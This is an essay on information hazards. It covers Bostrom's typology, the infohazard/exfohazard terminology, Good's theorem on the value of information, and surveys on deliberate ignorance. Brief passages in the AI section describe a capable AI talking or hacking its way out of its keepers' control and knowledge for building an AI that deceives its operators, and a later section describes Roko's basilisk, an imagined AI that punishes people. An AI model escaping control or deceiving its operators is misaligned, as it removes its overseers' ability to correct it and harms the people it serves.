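# Exfohazards, infohazards and the typology of information hazards

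## What an information hazard is and how Bostrom sorts them

An information hazard is a risk that comes from true information spreading, or from the chance that it will spread. The usual example is the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. A much milder one is the ending of a novel, told to somebody halfway through it. Biosecurity specialists use the term when they argue about which experiments to publish, and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety use it when they decide whether to release even an incomplete account of how to build a system that pursues goals. The original definition covers both information that harms the person who learns it, as the spoiler does, and information that doesn't harm its holder but becomes dangerous as it reaches people who would misuse it, as the virus sequence does.

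### The definition and its limits

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". His 2009 draft had the same abstract, below a line from Ecclesiastes, "he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow".

The words "might spread" mean that the definition includes secrets that have not leaked. A weapon blueprint in a safe is a hazard for as long as somebody could open the safe. The final clause covers two routes to harm: information can do damage directly, as bad news does, or it can enable someone to do damage. An information hazard is a risk, so the harm need not happen. *What Are Information Hazards?*, a 2020 explainer from the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the example of a paper on a plausibly dangerous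 technology that later turns out to be safe. The paper was still an information hazard when it came out. When nobody can name a specific way for the harm to happen, the group prefers the term "potential information hazard", because otherwise "information hazard" would apply to all biological research and be meaningless.

Bostrom restricts the term to true information. He leaves out false information because its harms are obvious, as when a patient wrongly believes a carcinogenic drug to be safe. The restriction doesn't fully exclude false doctrines, because a true statement can report what people believe or what a text contains. In one of his examples, a man named Bob believes that a certain scripture is literally true and means to do whatever it commands. Bob doesn't yet know that it commands people to drink sea water. If someone tells him, he will drink it and come to harm through a true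 report of a bad instruction.

Bostrom also leaves out commands, which he calls in a footnote a trivial way for speech to cause harm. A dictator who proclaims "Invade that country!" passes on information, and the consequences may be terrible, but the harm comes from the act of giving an order that others obey.

Information that counts as a hazard in Bostrom's typology may still do far more good than harm, because the typology lists only the ways information can do damage. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from toxicology. In 2013, researchers reported an apparently new type of botulinum toxin and, with the journal's agreement, kept its genetic sequence out of public databases because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. The sequence was clearly an information hazard, but withholding it also reduced the number of groups that could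 work on a treatment. When other laboratories finally obtained the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution had hindered assessment of the risk.

Whether information counts as a hazard also depends on whose point of view one takes. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding and arrest him, the information has harmed him, but Bostrom thinks this can be a good thing and that one shouldn't then call it a risk. To the criminal it is still a hazard, because someone might report his whereabouts. Similarly, when a job applicant loses out to a rival who knew more, the applicant suffers and the employer presumably gains, though nobody meant any harm. The definition doesn't specify a point of view, so the label "information hazard" isn't very informative until somebody adds who stands to lose.

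### Six ways for information to pass

Bostrom first sorts information hazards into six types by "transfer mode", the form in which the information passes from one party to another.

A *data hazard* comes from specific, detailed information. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.

An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, without the details. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Bostrom adds that showing that something is possible can itself provide valuable information. Once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, every other country knows that the effort can succeed, even if it learns nothing about how.

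An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already "known". Bostrom explains that there are countless ways of doing harm and an adversary has to find out which would work best, so anyone who singles out a few especially potent ones makes that search easier. For example, if a country concentrates its public debate on defence against viral attack, it signals that viruses are more promising to explore than conventional explosives or chemical weapons. The better defenders are at identifying their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary.

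Two historical cases in Lewis and colleagues seem to fit this description, though the paper doesn't use Bostrom's label. Japan learned from the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them. Later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a bioterror programme. Clumsy suppression can have the same effect. One example is Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considers rather dull but which became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, tried to ban it.

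A *template hazard* comes from presenting something that others can copy. Bostrom's formal definition is vague (a template "enables distinctive modes of information transfer"), but his examples make it clearer. A company's internal processes or organisational structure may give it an advantage, and a competitor can imitate them even if no one has written them down as instructions. People also shape their personalities by emulating others, sometimes without noticing, so a bad role model can be a hazard.

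With a *signalling hazard*, the content matters less than what it reveals about the sender. Some research topics attract crackpots, so a serious academic who takes one up risks undeserved damage to his reputation. Society may also suffer if the ablest researchers avoid these topics and leave important areas unstudied, or if they use needless formalism and expensive apparatus because crackpots find those hard to mimic.

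The last is the *evocation hazard*, in which the harm comes from how the information is presented. A vivid description of an event can trigger psychological processes that a dry account of the same event would not.

### A second classification, by effect

Bostrom also sorts hazards by the kind of harm they do, and he means this scheme to be used together with the six modes. Every case is then classified by how the information travels and what damage follows. The bad role model is a template hazard by mode and a "role model hazard" by effect. When a military secret gets out, the effect is that an enemy grows stronger, while the mode might be data (spies copy the blueprints) or, as Bostrom notes, ideas, attention or templates.

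The second scheme has six groups.

| Group | Types that Bostrom puts in it | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | Enemy, competitiveness, intellectual property, commitment and knowing-too-much hazards | A blackmailer has no hold over his target until the target learns what he has |
| Risks to social organisation and markets | Norm, information asymmetry, unveiling and recognition hazards | Buyers of health insurance learn their genetic risks, insurers don't, premiums rise and healthy buyers leave |
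| Risks of irrationality and error | Ideological, distraction and temptation, role model, biasing, de-biasing, neuropsychological and information-burying hazards | People who have just seen a high number on a wheel of fortune give higher estimates of how many countries Africa has |
| Risks to valuable states and activities | Psychological reaction hazards (disappointment, spoiler, mindset), belief-constituted value hazard, embarrassment hazard | A football fan hears the result before he can watch the replay |
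| Risks from information technology systems | Information system hazards: failure and misuse of infrastructure, plus, in his summary table, artificial intelligence hazard | A state database works exactly as designed and helps a later, worse government to act against dissenters |
| Risks from development | Development hazard | Basic physics opens the way to the atomic bomb |

For questions about publishing research, two of these types matter more than the rest.

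An *enemy hazard* exists when obtaining some information would make an actual or potential enemy stronger and therefore a greater threat. Bostrom's example is military research. A country pays to develop new weapons and tactics, but its enemy learns about them by watching, spying or picking up leaks, and soon has the same weapons to use against it in the next war. Some weapons would help the enemy more even if both sides had them. Bostrom suggests that the United States might do well not to push the development of electromagnetic pulse weapons, because it depends unusually heavily on electronics.

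Bostrom then argues that a country far ahead in weapons technology may lose by extending its lead. If secrets leak faster as the technological gap widens, perhaps no country can stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemy. Each new generation the leader introduces then helps the follower advance too. The lead stays the same size, but both countries advance faster and may reach a level where wars are more destructive. If there is also a limit to how good weapons can get, the leader eventually runs out of room to innovate and loses its advantage. A leader in that position should advance only as fast as it must to keep an acceptable lead. The argument depends heavily on the assumption about leaks, which Bostrom qualifies with "perhaps" and doesn't support with data. He also describes the opposite case, in which a leader makes discoveries steadily enough to stay a few steps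 ahead despite the leaks.

A *development hazard* arises when progress in some field gives people new technological, organisational or economic capabilities that have bad consequences, regardless of who is competing with whom. In the central example, physicists who had in many cases entered the profession for the joy of discovery found themselves complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom includes the earlier basic research in quantum and particle physics, although those researchers were not trying to build anything. He thinks their innocence was perhaps excusable at the time, but that a generation with more history to look back on has less of an excuse. Medical and agricultural advances that reduce infant mortality also qualify, because they might lead to overpopulation, though he adds that this doesn't make them a bad idea.

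Bostrom admits that the line between the two types is "somewhat vague", and one technology can be both. Roughly, a technology is an enemy or competitiveness hazard if the worry is that it would strengthen a given rival relative to us. It is a development hazard if the worry is that it would probably cause a severe accident, or that a wide range of people, groups or states could abuse it.

### Where artificial intelligence goes

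Readers often get this part of the typology wrong, partly because the paper is inconsistent. Its summary table lists "artificial intelligence hazard" as a kind of information system hazard, next to computer failures and the misuse of databases, but the body of the paper mostly excludes it from that category. An old encyclopedia entry on the discussion site LessWrong, *Information hazard*, also gives artificial intelligence hazard as an example of Bostrom's sub-types.

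Bostrom defines an information system hazard as a risk that some input or interaction will make a non-human information system behave badly. Examples include worms, viruses and corrupted financial databases. An artificial intelligence hazard is a risk that comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication. Bostrom contrasts it with a "robot hazard", where the threat comes from what a machine can physically do, such as an autonomous vehicle that carries missiles and can launch them on its own initiative. A very capable program, by contrast, might start with only a text connection to its human keepers and still talk or hack its way out. He does not count either as an information system hazard because the harm in both cases has to do with the "agency" of the system itself, though he makes an exception for special cases like a computer virus that infects an AI's operating system. In a footnote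 he concedes that an AI is in some sense an information system, but so is a human brain, and a category that included every risk from intelligence would be too mixed to be useful.

Bostrom says AI still belongs in the typology in the same way as any other potentially dangerous technological development, in most cases as a development hazard. He adds that people who build AI may draw on neuroscience, cognitive science, computer science, the foundations of probability theory and semiconductor physics.

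The information hazard is the knowledge that would let somebody build an AI that deceives its operators, not the AI itself, though the AI is also dangerous. Even small, innocent-looking parts of that knowledge can be hazardous, as they were in particle physics. If the knowledge would mainly help one known rival, "enemy hazard" or "competitiveness hazard" would be the better name.

### What the typology does not settle

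Bostrom doesn't say whether the transfer modes exclude one another, but his examples strongly suggest that they don't. For example, a government elsewhere might see a surveillance database as an inspiring precedent, which he cross-references to both idea hazard and attention hazard. It might also see the database as a justification, which he files under norm hazard, the risk that information will disturb the shared expectations on which a social norm rests.

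*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that large language models can bring people with limited training in bioscience to expert level or above. Its impact statement cites Bostrom and classes the publication itself as a potential "attention hazard". That label is defensible if would-be misusers already knew what the models could do. If they didn't, the paper demonstrates that something is possible, which is Bostrom's own illustration of an idea hazard. The researchers left out operational detail, so they held back the data hazard while accepting the attention or idea hazard. It's probably better to ask which modes apply to a case, and how strongly, than to look for a single correct category.

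Bostrom also declines to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. His typology covers everything from a spoiled football match to a nuclear war, so finding a place for something in the table doesn't show that it is too dangerous to publish. He leaves the policy question open too, though he remarks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard didn't exist, and that secrecy has often served special interests. He suspects that the strongest argument for an uncompromising freedom of inquiry is itself about an information hazard, because norms of truthfulness are fragile and convenient exceptions might wreck them.

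### Sorting by actor instead

People making decisions about particular papers may want a smaller typology. *Bioinfohazards*, a September 2019 forum post by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, sorts the risks of sharing biological information into four types, according to whether the information reaches a malicious or a merely careless actor and whether it consists of a concept or of implementation details.

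In their invented example of a concept reaching a malicious actor, a biosecurity researcher publishes a paper on the weak points of a water supply and a terrorist reads it. They worry about this partly because researchers probably outnumber bioterrorists and tend to be better educated, so most new ideas will come from the defenders. A concept reaches a careless actor when somebody hears of an interesting possibility and tries it without thinking about the damage. A real case comes from New Zealand, where rabbit haemorrhagic disease began to spread in 1997. Australia had approved the virus for pest control, but New Zealand's government refused when organisations asked it to do the same. The authorities believe that farmers then smuggled the virus in and released it.

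Implementation details can help a malicious actor who already has the idea but lacks the means. For example, the smallpox genome, which is publicly available online, might provide part of the means. The careless actor might be a student who copies a technique from a conference talk and misses the few sentences in the original paper about a necessary safeguard.

The division by content is close to Bostrom's distinction between idea hazard and data hazard. The division by actor has no counterpart among his transfer modes and only a partial one among his effects. Enemy hazard covers the malicious reader, but the careless reader has no separate type and presumably falls under development hazard, which includes accidents. The scheme gains this distinction between actors but leaves out signalling and evocation. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that Bostrom's attention hazard is broader than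 their four combinations. It also includes useful ideas that, in the hands of clever and well-meaning people, lead to catastrophe once they attract enough attention and money. Their example is the fears about the pace of AI development and investment.

Lewis and colleagues, whose peer-reviewed article adopts Bostrom's definition, explain that the danger of information depends heavily on who has it. The same fact can be dangerous in the hands of a rogue state and harmless in those of a lone terrorist who lacks the equipment to use it. If the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, publishing something easy to discover is less dangerous, because they already know it or soon will. But if they are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy insight may give most of them something they would never have worked out by themselves.

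They also consider information that is only one piece of a puzzle. Such a piece is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown. The most hazardous piece is the one that is hardest to find, which might be a broadly useful technique or unwritten practical knowledge rather than an experimental result. The hazard can also change over time. Crawford and colleagues note that the smallpox genome wasn't particularly dangerous when it first went online, because nobody could yet synthesize an organism's DNA from scratch. It became more dangerous as DNA synthesis grew cheap.

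### Words

Writers disagree about what "infohazard" means. Many treat it as short for "information hazard". *Information hazard*, an encyclopedia page on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, gives the two as synonyms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also uses the word broadly, proposing committees for "infohazard adjudication" whose first task is to write down who could misuse a piece of research and how. Others keep the word for information that harms the person who learns it. Convergence Analysis considers this narrower use a mistake, but the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends it in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* and proposes "exfohazard" for other information hazards. A commenter on his post objects that people in biodefence already use "infohazard" in the broad sense and should be able to keep doing so. The blogger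 eukaryote had earlier suggested "cognitohazard" for the narrow sense, but the term has not caught on.

From here on, *information hazard* has Bostrom's broad meaning. *Infohazard* means only information that harms the person who learns it. *Exfohazard* means information that does not harm the individual who holds it, and may benefit them, but does net harm if it spreads. These definitions may cause confusion, because most of what biosecurity writers call an infohazard is an exfohazard here. Sources that use "infohazard" in the broad sense are noted as they come up.

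## Information that harms the person who learns it

A piece of information is an infohazard for someone if she is worse off knowing it than not knowing it, assuming everyone else's knowledge stays the same. The ending of a novel is an infohazard for a reader who is halfway through. The blueprint of a nuclear weapon normally isn't one for an engineer who studies it, because knowing it leaves her no worse off, even if her knowledge is bad for other people.

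The test for harm to the learner holds other people's knowledge fixed, which excludes harm that comes from the information spreading. The one exception is that other people may find out *that* the learner knows something, because some harms to her, such as blackmail, depend on somebody else being able to count on her knowledge.

The same information can harm one person and not another. The blogger eukaryote gives the example of learning that Amazon will deliver a five-pound bag of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet, whenever one likes. This is a hazard only to people who love them. Eukaryote compares it to a papercut, which is very minor but still an injury.

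### How fiction shaped the word

Fiction has made the idea sound more exotic. In David Langford's 1988 short story "BLIT", a fractal image called a basilisk kills people who see it. The SCP Foundation, a collaborative website of horror stories written as the files of a secret organisation, describes many objects that harm whoever perceives or understands them. In 2020, eukaryote proposed the term "cognitohazard", taken from SCP, with Langford's basilisk as the prototype.

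The first version of that proposal used "memetic hazard" instead. A writer from Convergence Analysis objected that memes are ideas that spread and mutate, whether true or false, so the phrase suggests harm from catchy ideas in general rather than harm to one knower. eukaryote agreed and quickly changed the word. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that people already used "memetic hazard" for harm to the knower and that a second meaning would cause confusion like that between the Council of Europe, the European Council and the Council of the European Union. In his own work he had largely adopted "direct information hazard", a term from Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford. He considered it precise but admitted that it wasn't catchy.

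The nearest real thing to Langford's basilisk is probably photosensitive epilepsy, which flickering lights or certain geometric patterns can trigger. Bostrom classifies it as a neuropsychological hazard, meaning harm that arises from the particular way human brains work. In 1997 a Japanese cartoon used a strobe effect to show an explosion. Between 5 and 10% of viewers had mild symptoms and 685 children went to hospital by ambulance, though some may have suffered from mass hysteria, and nobody reported lasting damage. It's doubtful whether this counts as harm from information, since the flashes would have had the same effect if they had conveyed no information. In more ordinary cases the harm depends on what the learner feels or does next, or on how others respond to her.

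### Good's theorem

Free information does no harm, on average, to someone with no rivals, no weaknesses and no feelings about the news itself. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a three-page note in 1967, showing that a person who looks at free evidence before choosing never has a lower expected utility than one who chooses without it. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on a lot of evidence about a horse to one based on a little, if both are correct relative to their evidence.

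For example, suppose option A pays 10 or 0 with equal chance, and option B always pays 6. Someone who has to choose immediately expects 5 from A, so she takes B and gets 6. Now suppose she can first find out, at no cost, what A will pay. She takes A if it will pay 10 and B if it will pay 0. Before finding out, she can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8, so the information is worth 2 to her.

Less reliable information is worth less. If a tip about A is right 80% of the time, A is worth 8 after a good tip, so she takes it, and 2 after a bad one, so she takes B. She expects 7 overall. If the tip is right only 55% of the time, A is worth at most 5.5, so she takes B whatever the tip says. The tip no longer helps her, but it doesn't harm her either, because she can ignore it.

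The general proof is short. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, lays it out along Good's lines. Let the Hᵢ be the possible states of the world, the Aⱼ the available acts, and uᵢⱼ the utility of act Aⱼ in state Hᵢ. Let the Eₖ be the possible results of a free observation, exactly one of which will occur. For each act and each result, define

f(j,k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

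This is the contribution that result Eₖ makes to the expected utility of act Aⱼ. Someone who chooses now has to pick one act for all the results together:

value of choosing now = maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result separately. By Bayes' theorem, P(Eₖ) P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) = P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ), and so

value of looking first = Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k)

The two expressions differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. The second person can do just as well as the first by picking the same act after every result. She does strictly better unless one act is best after every possible result. In the example, A contributes 5 and 0, and B contributes 3 and 3. Choosing now gives 6, the larger of 5 + 0 and 3 + 3, while looking first gives 5 + 3 = 8.

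Others had seen this before Good. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in a note unpublished in his lifetime. L. J. Savage, whose decision theory Good used, proved a form of the theorem in 1954.

The theorem compares expectations from before the fact is learned, so a true fact can still leave an ideal reasoner worse off through bad luck. With the 80% tip, one time in ten the tip is favourable and A pays 0, so she gets nothing instead of a certain 6. It is true that she received the tip, and she used it properly. If such bad luck counted, almost any fact would be an infohazard for somebody, so it's probably better not to count it.

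### What the proof assumes

Skyrms states the conditions in *The Value of Knowledge*. Finding out must not change the situation. Costello violates this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. The information must also be free in the strict sense that an outcome is worth the same to the learner whether or not she knew it was coming.

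She must also be certain that she will revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines two people who fail these conditions and so should not want to see the result of an experiment. One is a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a "mindworm" that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. The other, the compulsive loser, draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then deliberately picks the worst option.

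Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to uncertain evidence, which makes people more or less confident of something without making them certain. According to Skyrms, the essential requirement is that the learner trusts her future opinions now. If she supposes that she will put the chance of rain at 30% tomorrow, then on that supposition she must put it at 30% today. Ulysses doesn't meet this requirement when he sails towards the sirens. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he thinks they would still be dangerous if it did. He therefore arranges not to hear the song, and to be unable to steer if he does.

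The theorem also depends on judging acts by what they cause, so it fails in evidential decision theory, which judges them by what they indicate. Skyrms uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which a player can take an opaque box alone or also take a transparent box with $1,000 in it. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that he would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would take both. An evidential player takes only the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Suppose the predictor offers him a free look inside, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who look. He will presumably refuse, because once he has seen the contents he will have no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, and people who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty.

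Economists draw a similar conclusion. In *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues note that standard economic models can't produce deliberate ignorance in any meaningful way, because they assume a person can look at free data privately and process it perfectly. If information harms its learner on average, at least one of these conditions must have failed.

### Other people respond

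Bostrom defines a *commitment hazard* as a risk that learning something will weaken one's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. His example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A game theorist might play blindfolded. He can't see how far away the other car is, so he can't reliably swerve at the last moment. The other driver knows this and, being rational, gives way.

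The blindfold helps the game theorist because the other driver's behaviour depends on what that driver thinks he can see. If that behaviour were fixed, the game theorist would do better with his eyes open. He would keep the advantage and still have the information if he could peep under the blindfold without anyone suspecting.

Blackmail works in a similar way. The target would often be better off if the blackmailer's letter got lost, assuming the blackmailer wouldn't release the material anyway. If he would, the letter could help her by warning her.

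A more complicated case comes from nuclear strategy. A threat to launch a nuclear first strike is hard to believe, because carrying it out would do so much harm to the country that made it. A country can more credibly threaten to start a crisis that *might* get out of hand, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. Bostrom points out that such a threat needs real uncertainty. Suppose country A learns exactly how it would behave in a crisis, and country B knows only that A has learned this. If A knew that a crisis would end in nuclear war, it would be less likely to threaten to start the crisis. B can therefore take the threat as a sign that the crisis would be safe, and is less likely to give in. By learning how it would behave, A has weakened its own threat.

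Other people may also attack or shun somebody simply for having the information, which Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard.

### Weak will and bias

Information can harm people who can't rely on their own self-control, even when no adversary is involved. People often resist a temptation by putting it out of their minds, and information about the tempting thing makes that harder. Bostrom's example of a *temptation hazard* is a recovering alcoholic who comes across a vivid description of an expensive wine. The description makes him less likely to abstain, even though he knows abstaining is best and may believe nothing false about the wine or his own health.

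A *biasing hazard* makes a person's beliefs less accurate. In one of Bostrom's examples, a person who already overestimates his abilities gets a good score on a trivia quiz. The score is very weak evidence of ability, and an ideal reasoner would become only slightly more confident. This person takes it as further proof of his excellence and ends up further from the truth. Learning about cognitive biases can also backfire, because it can give people clever arguments for dismissing every objection to what they already think. Medical researchers guard against bias by running drug trials in which neither patients nor doctors know who got the drug. That information would be relevant and easy to get, but the researchers arrange not to have it because they don't trust themselves to handle it properly.

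Correcting a bias can also harm the person who holds it. Someone who overrates himself may seem more competent because he is confident, and other people may promote him or vote for him as a result. He could lose those benefits if he learned to assess himself accurately. Bostrom calls this a de-biasing hazard.

### When ignorance is worth something

Knowledge can also make the learner's life worse even if she reasons perfectly and faces no opponent. A *spoiler hazard* is the risk that early disclosure will destroy fun that depends on suspense. A football fan who hears the result too soon loses that suspense, although the match is unchanged and his only decision is whether to watch.

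A *disappointment hazard* is the risk that bad news will hurt the person who receives it. Bostrom imagines a mother on her deathbed whose only son has died in a distant war. She spends her last days in despair if the letter arrives quickly, but dies in peace if the post is slow. With many disappointments, the person is bound to hear the news eventually and only the timing can change, but the mother may never have to find out.

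Bostrom counts the letter as a hazard because it would harm her in one respect, but he doesn't conclude that it would be bad for her overall. She might want to change her will, and some moral theories hold that a life is worse if the person living it doesn't know the truth about what matters most to her, however pleasant it feels. The test used here compares her whole position with and without the knowledge, so the letter is an infohazard only if the despair outweighs whatever she gains by knowing. People who disagree about what makes a life go well may therefore disagree about whether the letter is an infohazard, even if they agree on all the facts.

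The earlier example can include this kind of harm. Suppose that learning A will pay 0 causes distress worth 5 units. This happens half the time, so looking first has an expected value of 8 − 2.5 = 5.5, and she would do better to choose B blind, which is worth 6. If the distress were worth less than 4 units, looking would still be better. This result is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that information is free, because here the information can cause distress.

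### How many people prefer not to know

*Cassandra's Regret*, a 2017 article by Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, tries to measure how common such preferences are. It defines deliberate ignorance as choosing not to know the answer to a question of personal interest even when the answer is free. It lists four motives: avoiding bad news, keeping suspense, gaining a strategic advantage, and being fair (a jury, for example, often doesn't hear about a defendant's earlier crimes). Its surveys cover only the first two.

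A survey company interviewed 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, face to face in their homes. It chose both samples to match each country's population by age, gender, region and size of settlement. Everyone answered the same ten questions, five about events the researchers classed as negative and five about events they classed as positive. The German answers were as follows.

| Would you want to know... | No | Yes |
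|---|---|---|
| when your partner will die | 89.5% | 4.0% |
| from what cause your partner will die | 90.4% | 4.5% |
| when you will die | 87.7% | 4.2% |
| from what cause you will die | 87.3% | 6.3% |
| whether your new marriage will end in divorce | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| the result of a football match you are watching on a recording | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| what you are getting for Christmas | 59.6% | 6.8% |
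| whether there is life after death | 56.9% | 43.1% |
| whether a sapphire you bought abroad is genuine | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| the sex of your child before birth | 40.3% | 43.4% |

Where the figures don't add up to 100%, the remaining participants were uncertain or, for the sex of the child, left the decision to their partner. The Spanish results were similar overall, but more Spaniards wanted their Christmas presents to be a surprise (69.2%) and fewer wanted to wait to learn the sex of a child (34.7%). Only 1.1% of the Germans and 0.6% of the Spaniards wanted to know the answer to every question.

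Much of this information would be useful. As Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero point out, someone who knew when her partner would die could plan how much to save and when to stop a toxic treatment. They explain the refusals by anticipated regret. In their theory, a person considers how much better or worse each possible answer would make her feel than staying ignorant, and bases her decision on the most extreme of these feelings. In their example, a 50-year-old thinking about her date of death might rate an early one at −50, an average one at 0 and a late one at +20. The −50 is furthest from zero, so she prefers not to know. She doesn't weight the ratings by probability. If she had only a 10% chance of an early death and a 60% chance of a late one, the expected value of knowing would be −5 + 12 = +7, and an expected-utility maximiser with the same feelings would ask for the date.

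The evidence for this theory is fairly weak. The theory implies that people who avoid risk in gambles are also more likely to prefer ignorance. They were, but only by about 4 percentage points on average for gambles over gains and 3 for gambles over losses. The researchers didn't measure how strongly people felt about each answer, so they couldn't test the decision rule directly.

The high percentages also need to be interpreted with care. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero picked events that seemed likely to produce deliberate ignorance and left out those where knowing has only advantages, such as next week's lottery numbers. They describe the results as an existence proof for these ten events. The sapphire question doesn't quite fit their definition, because the test would cost 50 euros. All the questions were hypothetical, and earlier studies of real medical tests usually found lower refusal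 rates, between 10 and 30%. In a study in Malawi, about 20% of adults at risk of HIV chose not to learn their test results, even with money on offer. The questions and populations differ too much for a direct comparison, but the lower rates suggest that people may be more willing to find out when the answer is actually available and they can act on it.

The surveys also measure what people expect. Someone who chooses not to learn her date of death thinks that knowing it would make her life worse, and she could be mistaken.

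### Updateless agents

Some people who work on decision theory argue that a well-designed agent could be immune to infohazards. An ordinary agent learns a fact and then chooses the best action given that fact. An *updateless* agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything, where a policy lists what to do after each possible observation. It can still use information, because its policy can be "push the red button if the light is red and the blue button if the light is blue."

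The argument for immunity is similar to Good's proof. An agent can adopt the policy of ignoring an observation and acting as it would have without it. The best policy can't be worse than that one, at least by the agent's original beliefs, so being able to observe something can't lower its expected utility. The argument also works in some cases where Good's conditions fail. In Newcomb's problem, an updateless player can accept the free look because he has decided in advance to take only the opaque box whatever he sees, and a predictor who can foresee this will probably have put the million there. In chicken, a driver doesn't need a blindfold if everybody knows that his policy is to go straight.

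But the guarantee depends on how accurate the original beliefs are. If both drivers adopt the policy of going straight, they crash. Each wants to commit before finding out whether the other has, because learning that the other has committed would give him a reason to swerve. The result is a *commitment race*, in which both sides hurry to make decisions they may badly regret. An updateless driver could choose a subtler policy, such as going straight just often enough to make bullying unprofitable, but whether this works depends on the other driver's policy, which he has to guess. He could also let his policy depend on what he learns about the other driver, but then he has to decide in advance which facts should count, and he can get that wrong too. An agent that ignores too many facts loses the benefits of learning that Good's theorem describes.

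A simpler problem with the claim of immunity is that a policy about how to act protects an agent only from harm that comes through its actions or through other agents' predictions of them. The dying mother suffers as soon as she reads the letter, whatever she then does. She could adopt a policy of not opening letters, but that would be avoiding the hazard, which anyone can do. Temptation harms the alcoholic because he can't stick to the good policy he already has, a problem that an agent that always sticks to its policy never had. So updatelessness seems to help with some commitment hazards, provided that other agents can recognise the policy and the original beliefs were reasonable, but it does little for spoilers or grief.

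### Roko's basilisk

The most famous alleged infohazard in discussions of AI comes from a 2010 post on LessWrong, in which a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known it could exist and hadn't helped create it. This threat, a kind of blackmail, could influence only people who had thought about it, so understanding the argument would put a reader in danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which helped make it famous. He later said that he had never thought the argument was correct, and that he objected to somebody publishing what they believed to be a hazard to readers.

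Critics object that once the AI exists, punishing people uses up resources and can't change what they did. A commitment to punish them would make sense only if it influenced people beforehand, so a person who firmly ignores such threats gives the AI no reason to make one. Critics also argue that nobody can predict a future AI's motives in enough detail for the threat to work like ordinary blackmail, and that other imaginable AIs might punish the opposite behaviour.

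If the critics are right, the post contained no dangerous truth about the future, but it could still frighten a reader who found it convincing. That harm would resemble the case of Bob and the sea water, which Bostrom classes as an ideological hazard.

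## Information that harms only when it spreads

In a July 2022 post, Yudkowsky argued that information that harms society when it spreads needs a different name from information that harms the person who learns it. His example was a cheap way to make a nuclear weapon out of household materials. Knowing the method wouldn't harm the person who discovered it, and she might even profit by conquering territory or selling the method to someone who could. But society as a whole would much rather nobody knew the method than everybody did.

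His more realistic example is the DNA sequence of smallpox. He would prefer that nobody knew it, but he doesn't expect reading it to damage his own thinking. One commenter admitted to saving a copy in a text file simply because it was available.

Yudkowsky contrasts both examples with a book spoiler, which a reader might pay a penny not to hear. People on Reddit and Discord hide endings behind spoiler tags for the reader's sake, whereas people usually keep secrets for their own. He therefore wants to reserve "infohazard" for information that an individual would respond to with "Don't tell me that". Someone who was offered the weapon method wouldn't say this for her own sake, though she might well say "don't tell anybody else".

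He worried about using "infohazard" for both because the word had picked up "strange and mystical connotations" from its use for information that harms its knower. Claims about smallpox are more mundane. They concern information that helps the average person who hears it but has "net negative externalities if lots of people know it". An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who causes it.

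Yudkowsky considered several names for this kind of information. When he first posted the argument on Facebook, his favourite suggestions were "malinfo" and "sociohazard", and he leaned towards the second. He then came to prefer "outfohazard", a pun on the "in" of "infohazard" suggested by a LessWrong user called shminux. But his mind kept changing this to "exfohazard", so he decided that was probably the right word. One commenter had complained that "outfohazard" is an excellent retort to someone who has just said "infohazard" but means nothing by itself. "Exfohazard" partly shares this problem, because readers have to recognise both the Latin prefix *ex-*, "out of", and the word it plays on.

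### Private and social value

Good's theorem is about one person who learns something, and doesn't cover what happens to her if her neighbours learn it too. Economists had studied this problem long before anyone named it. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) showed that information can be worth a lot to one person and nothing to the community.

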